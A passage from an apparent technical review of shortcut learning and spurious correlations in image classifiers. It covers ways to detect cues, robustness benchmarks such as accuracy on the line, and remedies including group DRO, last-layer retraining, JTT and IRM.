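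One person checked ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed a selection of these using real photographs that show the cue but not the object, so they didn't need masks. Four networks all classified empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The ordinary test set can't reveal this kind of error if every feeder in it appears with a hummingbird.

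The test set Spurious ImageNet contains 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, each showing the cue without the class it is associated with. A network is scored by how well its predicted probability for the class separates these photographs from genuine pictures of the class. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet, had a mean AUC of 0.803, where 1 is perfect separation. A photograph was included only if at least two of four chosen networks had mistaken it for the class, so the score measures how susceptible a network is to difficult examples and does not estimate how often it makes such mistakes in use.

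### When heatmaps fail

Most of these searches depend on heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright spot on an elephant could mean that the network used the animal's shape, texture or colour. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may also miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations reveal a cue that the user does not expect. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed the reliance with the spurious score. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes when an image contained them, but were much worse at revealing the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it, so highlighting a suspected cue does not prove that the network uses it as a shortcut.

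The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions. With each of three types of explanation, and no warning about possible cues, the median was 3, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for only one type of explanation, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user has named in advance.

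*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. However, a person may still overlook a difference that the score can measure.

The success with the aeroplanes is compatible with these failures, because Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps of pictures that contained the blue padding, whereas Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by explaining images without it. A search with heatmaps should therefore include the training images, since any cue the network learned from them must appear there. A suspicious cluster is a reason to run the tests in Step 2, which can confirm or rule out a shortcut.

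### Step 4: Look inside the network

Once a cue is known, researchers can try to find where the network encodes it. Le and colleagues defined a neuron spurious score, or s-score, for each unit of the last hidden layer. They produced a heatmap for unit i on image j with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to locate the regions which influence a unit. A threshold then turned the heatmap into a map b of ones and zeros. With a second map m that marks the cue's pixels, the score over N images is

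sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [ Σ (bᵢⱼ ⊙ mⱼ) / Σ bᵢⱼ ]

The inner sums run over pixels. If a unit's heatmap highlights 40 grid squares and 30 of them lie on the coloured patch, that image's score is 0.75. Le and colleagues averaged this score over 50 training images.

In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin photographs, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some units consistently responded to the patch and others to the lesion, while many in between responded to either, depending on the picture. Switching off the units with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%. Much of the information about the patch must therefore have been in the mixed units or acted through combinations of units.

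The s-score is a poor measure of reliance. Retraining only the last layer on equal groups raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the average s-score only changed from 0.40 to 0.39. Removing units throughout the network with PruSC gave a similar worst-group accuracy (73%) but an average s-score of 0.18. A vision transformer had a lower average s-score (0.23) than ResNet-18, probably because its units have more diffuse heatmaps, yet its worst-group accuracy was also lower (16%). The s-score locates units that respond to the cue's region, but the tests in Step 2 are still needed to find out whether the classifier's answer depends on those units.

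Earlier layers also mix the two kinds of information. Le and colleagues searched for a part of the ResNet-18 that could work without the benign pictures that had patches, and discarded the other connections. The patch then made little difference to accuracy within either class, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%. Some of the discarded connections had apparently also helped to recognise cancer.

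Bersch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision transformer misled by the background still held information about the object. The transformer gathers information from all image patches into a summary token and classifies the image from that token alone. The researchers also applied the final classifier to each patch in 75,000 pictures of objects on new backgrounds. In some of the wrong answers, many patches still indicated the right object, while the summary token moved away from it in the last layer. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. However, most of the accuracy loss on unusual backgrounds came from pictures where few patches indicated the object, which leaves little information for re-ranking to use.

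### What a passed test allows someone to claim

If a team adds a hospital's tag to 300 chest X-rays and none of the network's answers change, the true rate of change on similar X-rays could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. If the 300 X-rays were easy to classify, the result is also weak evidence about unclear ones, because a network may use the tag only when the lungs don't clearly indicate an answer. The test doesn't cover another hospital's tag or other traces a network can use to identify a hospital.

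The team can claim that it found no reliance on the cues it tested, under the changes it tried. That claim applies to one set of weights, so the team has to repeat the tests whenever it trains the network further.

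## Judging how much shortcuts cost on new data, and whether larger models avoid them

How much accuracy a classifier loses by relying on a cue depends on how often the cue disagrees with the label in new data. The classifier from the previous section is right on 98% of images where the two agree and on 40% of the others. If the share of disagreeing images rises from 5% to 20% and accuracy within each group stays the same, average accuracy falls by 0.15 × 58, or 8.7 points. If accuracy at a new site is 20 points lower, something else must explain the other 11.3, such as blurrier pictures or a cue that nobody recorded.

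Few datasets have the cue labels needed for this calculation, so researchers have mostly relied on comparing many models. They disagree about how much of the drop in performance on new data is due to shortcuts.

### Equal scores, unequal failures

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. If so, networks that score the same on i.i.d. test data may have learned different rules and should score differently on data from other distributions.

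D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for such differences in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied arbitrary choices that leave the i.i.d. score unchanged, such as the random seed for the starting weights, and ran stress tests, which compare subgroups, use shifted data or edit single inputs. In every application, networks with similar i.i.d. scores behaved differently under these tests. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good i.i.d. scores.

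A network may rely on a shortcut because of a structural failure, in which the best i.i.d. score requires the spurious feature, or because the problem is underspecified, in which case a network that ignores the feature would score just as well. Doctors' ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous can cause a structural failure. Their judgement may rely on information that is missing from the picture, so a network must use the ink to get the best possible i.i.d. score, and every well-trained network should share that fault. In an underspecified problem, removing the shortcut need not reduce i.i.d. accuracy.

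### Accuracy on the line

A different comparison seems to show that shortcuts matter less. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each dataset, they took models trained on the same kind of data and plotted each model's accuracy on an o.o.d. test set against its accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in o.o.d. accuracy that the line accounts for.

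| Training data | O.o.d. test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (camera traps), networks pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
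| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform. It replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The line then has the form

Φ⁻¹(o.o.d. accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) + b

Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0. A model with 90% i.i.d. accuracy has a transformed value of 1.28, which becomes 0.90 on the o.o.d. test, or 81.5% accuracy. A model with 97.7% i.i.d. accuracy falls to 91.9%, so the models' ranking doesn't change. Changing a network's settings, training length or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

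If networks gained i.i.d. accuracy mainly by relying more on unstable cues, their accuracy on new data should fall as i.i.d. accuracy rises, because the same cues would mislead them there. On these benchmarks both rise together, so this trade-off does not dominate. Shortcuts could still be lowering every model's accuracy on new data if all the models use the same cue.

In one experiment, Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures, without any training on CIFAR-10, so the networks could not have learned cues peculiar to that dataset. The accuracy gap between the original test set and the repeat collection shrank but did not disappear. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to explain part of the loss, through shortcuts or other adjustments to that dataset. The new pictures also seem to be harder for networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

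Camelyon17, the tissue benchmark, was a clear exception. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

### Effective robustness

The line provides a baseline for judging remedies. A model may do better on an o.o.d. test simply because it is a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher o.o.d. accuracy but loses far more. They define effective robustness as the difference between a model's o.o.d. accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts:

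ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracies of model f, and β is the o.o.d. accuracy predicted by a line fitted to ordinary models. The line in the example above gives predictions of 72.2% and 81.5%, so the model that starts at 80% has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and the other has −5.5 points.

A remedy can raise effective robustness while lowering o.o.d. accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in that accuracy that the remedy produces. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

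Among 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more varied data helped against several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its standard ImageNet accuracy predicts, based on the trend among ordinary models. On differently collected test sets, it was 1.1 to 2.1 points for three kinds of model trained on much more data, but −0.23 for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images. Effective robustness doesn't measure shortcut reliance, because a model that scores zero may rely on shortcuts as much as the ordinary models do.

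### Benchmarks that leave the cue intact

A rising line is evidence against harmful shortcuts only if the cue is misleading in the new data. In the cow-and-camel example, if the background matched the label in 93% of new pictures, the background rule would still be more accurate than the shape rule, which is right on 90%.

Miller and colleagues' explanation of the line has the same limit. In their simplified model, each class is a round cloud of points in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and their spread σ by γ, and moves their centres by an amount β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, this gives

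Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers lie near one line. But a shift that reverses a spurious correlation acts along the direction of the cue. The more weight a classifier gives to that cue, the more the last term lowers its accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular o.o.d. benchmarks lack shifts that reveal reliance on spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal it, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Their audit of DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of benchmarks, found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets, according to Stanford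 HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). FMoW is probably one of these datasets, because according to *Spawrious* (2023) its test images come from later years but do not reverse the correlations in the training data.

This makes such benchmarks poor tests of shortcut remedies, but it doesn't prove that harsher shifts are common in use. Someone applying a satellite classifier to next year's images may face a shift much like the one in FMoW, in which case the rising line is good news.

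In some real datasets, o.o.d. accuracy falls as i.i.d. accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten convolutional networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, those with higher i.i.d. accuracy had lower o.o.d. accuracy. The differences in i.i.d. accuracy were tiny, so they also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features, which made the trade-off obvious.

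The pattern vanished when they put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the models trained for ten passes, so earlier studies may have missed it for this reason. They found falling patterns to varying extents in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Where the pattern falls, a developer who chooses the model with the best i.i.d. score will miss the best one for new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also produce a falling pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

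Even when o.o.d. accuracy rises with i.i.d. accuracy over a whole test set, it can also fall as i.i.d. accuracy rises on a subset of the images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which o.o.d. images each model classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of images on which i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy were most negatively correlated, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

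For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 out-of-distribution images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. For one of Beery and colleagues' camera locations, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 over about 1,000 pictures, or 16% of the total. In PACS, where networks are trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Over the images that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations.

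These correlations show the direction of a trend but not its size, so more accurate models might do worse on the 55,000 X-rays by a fraction of a point or by ten points. The search also doesn't identify the cue, and automatically generated descriptions of the selected photographs were inconsistent. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the rising line is often an artefact of averaging, but they softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

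Developers also have no reliable way to estimate from unlabelled images how much shortcuts reduce a model's accuracy. Several methods predict accuracy on new data without labels, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets where subgroups have strong spurious correlations.

### When using a spurious feature is harmless or useful

If the background stays as reliable in use as it was in training, the background rule makes half as many mistakes as the shape rule. Whether the background rule is acceptable then depends on how much harm mistakes on the minority group do. Salaudeen and colleagues point to the association between gender and occupation, which may hold both in the training data and in use. A model that relies on it can have high average accuracy while misclassifying people who don't fit the pattern.

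A feature whose relation to the label changes between settings can still be useful if the classifier relearns that relation in each setting. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, do this without labels from the new setting. Their method first trains a classifier that uses only stable features, such as a digit's shape. It then takes this classifier's predictions on the new images as provisional labels, corrects for their expected errors, and uses them to learn how the unstable feature relates to the label in that setting.

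Coloured MNIST shows how a mediocre classifier can teach a better one. Shape is right 75% of the time, and colour agrees with the label in an unknown share c of the new images. If shape's mistakes have nothing to do with colour, the shape-based answer and the colour agree in a share

0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

of the images. Anyone can measure this share without labels. If it is 30%, then c is 10%, so colour nearly always indicates the wrong class. Reversing the colour rule makes it right 90% of the time.

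In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training scored 27.9% on the new images, the stable classifier 70.6% and the adapted classifier 88.1%. A network trained on labelled images from the test set scored 89.9%. Gains on real images were smaller. Adaptation raised accuracy on the PACS sketches from 69.7% to 71.8%, and all the methods performed about equally on Camelyon17 when properly tuned. The theory assumes that the stable feature keeps its relation to the label and that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. The method did well in one synthetic test that broke the independence condition, but it needs a reasonably stable classifier to start from, which is hard to obtain for images.

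### Larger models and broader training data

Training on many sources might weaken shortcuts, because a cue that is reliable in one source may fail in another. CLIP seemed to support this idea, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had typically built the test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and CLIP's weaknesses may be different.

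Wang and colleagues made CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) says the set covers 45 animals and takes its photographs from the nature app iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues report that CLIP models with various designs and training data did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, while ImageNet models were little affected. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the problem. However, the comparison with ImageNet models is biased against CLIP, because the set was designed to challenge CLIP.

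Later work questioned how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found drops of more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study. For two of them, isolating the object from its surroundings hardly changed the drops, which were about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal uses unedited photographs, so its results cannot separate these causes from the background.

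CLIP did better than ImageNet-style classifiers in *From What to How* (2025), whose test pictures included 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected, such as bird feeders without birds. Larger CLIP models again did better than smaller ones. But CLIP was weaker when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing, so which kind of model appears more robust depends on the cues in the test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues also warn, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), that when models are trained on much of the web, their training data may include the test domains. This makes it harder to find a truly new test for them.

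In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They started with 55,911 existing multiple-choice questions and kept the 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. In one example, the question is about the weather and the picture shows somebody holding an umbrella in sunshine. The researchers kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

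The table shows results for some of the 15 models they tested in 2025.

| Model | Original pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
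| Llama 3.2, 90 billion weights | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The larger Llama model did better on ordinary questions but no better on those with a misleading cue. The below-chance scores exaggerate how badly the models do, because Yang and colleagues chose the original pictures from those GPT-4o had got wrong. The two sets also contained different questions, so part of the gap between them may come from a difference in difficulty.

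The selection process also gives a rough idea of how common such errors were. GPT-4o attributed 15% of its own errors to a spurious feature, but only 1.1% passed every check. The true share could be much higher, because the reviewers could confirm only cues that people recognise and the last check required a large effect. The share could also differ on new data, since these questions came from ordinary benchmarks.

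Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 2 points. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) had a larger effect on a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After training on generated pictures with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen in that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that shortcuts contribute to ordinary accuracy, though training on a narrow set of artificial pictures could also have damaged other abilities.

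All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models resist such cues. *OODBench* (2026) found that vision-language models' losses on o.o.d. pictures correlated at −0.65 with their losses on difficult ordinary pictures, while losses on different samples of difficult pictures correlated with each other at above 0.9. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the o.o.d. failures, but the comparison doesn't establish that shortcuts caused them.

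## Reducing shortcuts when all the training data are available

The remedies available to a developer depend mostly on what they know about the training images. Some methods need a group label for every image, which records both its class and the suspected cue. Others need these labels for only a small set of images, or need to know only where each image came from. A more radical option is to replace the discriminative classifier with a generative one, which needs no information about cues. Methods that target one cue can, by weakening it, expose errors that another causes.

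### A group label for every training image

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The cow-and-camel dataset had 4,750 images in each majority group and 250 in each minority group. A developer can discard majority images at random until every group has 250, which leaves 1,000 of the 10,000. Alternatively, they can keep every image and give minority images 19 times the weight. Either way, a rule that uses only the background is no better than guessing.

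Subsampling discards most of the data. On Waterbirds, it cuts each of the four groups to 56 images, the size of the smallest, and so keeps 224 of 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps every image, but its effect can fade during training. The weight multiplies the gradient of an example's loss. For logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). A minority image with a weight of 19 therefore has a weighted gradient of magnitude 9.5 at the start of training, when its margin is 0. Once the network has memorised the image with a margin of 7, that magnitude is only 0.02, even if the network has not learned the core feature.

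Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared reweighting with subsampling on artificial data with a reliable core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. At their best, both methods worked well, but with reweighting the worst group's accuracy fell if training went on too long. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because training is much faster with it.

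Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), in the version by Sagawa and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training. It replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here g is a group, n_g is its number of training examples, and the sum runs over the examples in that group. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm shifts weight gradually:

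1. Give every group the same weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by the group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. After one example from each group, the weights move from 50% each to 45% and 55%. If the losses stayed the same, the weights after ten such rounds would be 13% and 87%.

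The method assumes that a group with a low training loss will also do well on new images. This fails when a network memorises the training images, because every group's training loss then approaches zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented their networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by using a penalty on large weights that was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

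| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The restrictions alone made ERM worse, because a network that cannot fit every example reaches the lowest average loss by misclassifying examples from the smallest groups. Group DRO and the restrictions therefore have to be used together.

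Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

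Reweighting by group size, which uses fixed weights, did nearly as well as group DRO on images. After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On a text task, however, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Group size doesn't indicate how hard a group is to fit, and for neural networks there may be no fixed weights that give the same solution as group DRO.

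### A small balanced set

Recording a cue for every training image is expensive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs only a small set of images with equally large groups. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Remove the last layer, pass the balanced images through the rest of the network, and record the outputs, which are the network's features.
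3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

DFR is based on the assumption that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on pictures of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. When the background had matched the bird in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. When it had always matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the others had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

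These networks had previously trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, and may have learned the core features there. But the researchers found similar results without such pre-training, using pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. Logistic regression could recover the harder feature from the network's outputs when the digit indicated the correct class in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but it failed to recover vehicles accurately when the digit always did.

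Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to the published results for group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

DFR cannot restore a feature that the earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They select features from all layers instead and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

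An experiment on texture by Kirichenko and colleagues also shows the limits of retraining only the last layer. They retrained it on the repainted ImageNet pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to weaken texture as a cue. In the cue-conflict test, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on such pictures had raised the share to 81%, so most of the shift from texture to shape requires different features in the earlier layers.

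The balanced images should also be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR works significantly better with held-out images than with images from the training set. The network may have memorised the training images, in which case a new last layer can classify them without using the core features.

### No group labels in the training set

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use one network's mistakes to find the minority examples. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

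1. Train a network with ERM, but stop after T passes through the data, before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each of the collected images repeated λ times.

Averaged over two image tasks and two text tasks, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with ERM, and average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

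The method assumes that the first network's mistakes are mostly minority examples. If T is too large, the network memorises all the training examples and leaves no mistakes to collect. If T is too small, the mistakes include many examples that are merely hard.

Wrong labels are a further danger. Suppose, in a variation on the cow-and-camel data, that the first network follows the background perfectly and 2% of the labels in every group are wrong. Of the 500 minority images, 490 have correct labels, and the network misclassifies all of these. Its predictions also differ from the labels of the 190 mislabelled majority images, so these are collected too and make up 28% of the collected images. If each collected image appears 19 times in the second training set, about 16% of the labels in that set are wrong.

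JTT still needs group labels in the validation set, because Liu and colleagues choose T and λ by worst-group accuracy. They found these labels essential for tuning JTT and related methods.

### Data from several environments

Developers often don't know which cue to record, but do know which hospital or camera each image came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, uses this information. An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions. IRM looks for features Φ such that a single classifier w on top of them is the best possible classifier in every environment:

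minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that this problem, with one minimisation inside another, is generally infeasible to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Compute the average loss separately for each environment.
2. Imagine multiplying all the network's scores by a number s, and compute how steeply each environment's loss would change with s at s = 1. This slope is zero if the scores already have the best scale for that environment.
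3. Add the squares of the slopes, multiplied by a constant λ, to the ordinary loss, and take a gradient step.

Suppose the two countries with different shares of cows on pasture each supply half the data, and the background agrees with the label in 80% of the images from the first and 90% of those from the second. The best weight for the background is the log-odds of agreement, which is 1.39 in the first country, 2.20 in the second and 1.73 on the pooled data. At the pooled weight, the slope is +0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second. The slopes cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM keeps this weight, but the penalty is positive because it squares each slope. If shape agrees with the label in 90% of the images from each country, its best weight is 2.20 in both, and the penalty at that weight is zero.

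The penalty would also be zero for a background that was equally reliable in both countries, however badly it failed in a third. Memorisation also weakens the penalty. An example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the slope, which is close to zero for large margins. A network that fits every training image confidently therefore has almost no penalty, even if it relies on the background. The main theoretical guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* explains.

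### How the choice of settings changes the ranking

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies widely between studies that all use a pre-trained ResNet-50. Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after a search over settings, Kirichenko and colleagues reported 74.9%, and Idrissi and colleagues reported 85.5%. A large gain over ERM may therefore be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline.

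Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and running each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Subsampling by group had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 89.1% against 85.5% for ERM. Group DRO had the highest on CelebA, at 86.9% against 79.7% for ERM. They found no statistically significant differences on either image dataset among the methods that used group labels in training.

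They then chose the settings by average accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over two image and two text datasets. The last column is the first set of results minus the losses they reported.

| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |
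| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Subsampling by class | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |

Every method lost at least ten points. Subsampling by group overtook group DRO, and JTT fell below ERM. Reweighting by class, which only makes the classes equally frequent, did better than JTT in both columns. Class reweighting helps because the classes in these datasets differ in size (only 15% of people in CelebA are blond), and the smallest group belongs to the rarer class.

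Using group labels only for tuning improved ERM by 15.6 points, whereas switching from the tuned ERM to group DRO would have added 7 points. Choosing the best of many networks by worst-group accuracy is therefore itself a way to reduce shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a developer who has a validation set with group labels should also train on it, as DFR does.

### A test with very few exceptions

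Delzer and Bender tested how well such methods work when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. They cite earlier independent benchmarks with mixed results, in some of which ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. In their study, published in April 2026, they trained ResNet-18 from scratch on nine datasets. Eight of these had only eight training images in each minority group. The ninth contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size predicted its maturity but did not define it.

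They then tried to correct each network with DFR, group DRO and three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** looks for the direction in which a cue shifts the outputs of one layer, for example by subtracting the average output for images without the cue from the average for images with it. It then removes that component from every image's outputs.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same direction but leaves the outputs alone. It adds a penalty to the loss for any sensitivity of the network's scores to changes in that direction.
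- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** uses a diffusion model to edit each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object's class has really changed. If it has not, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

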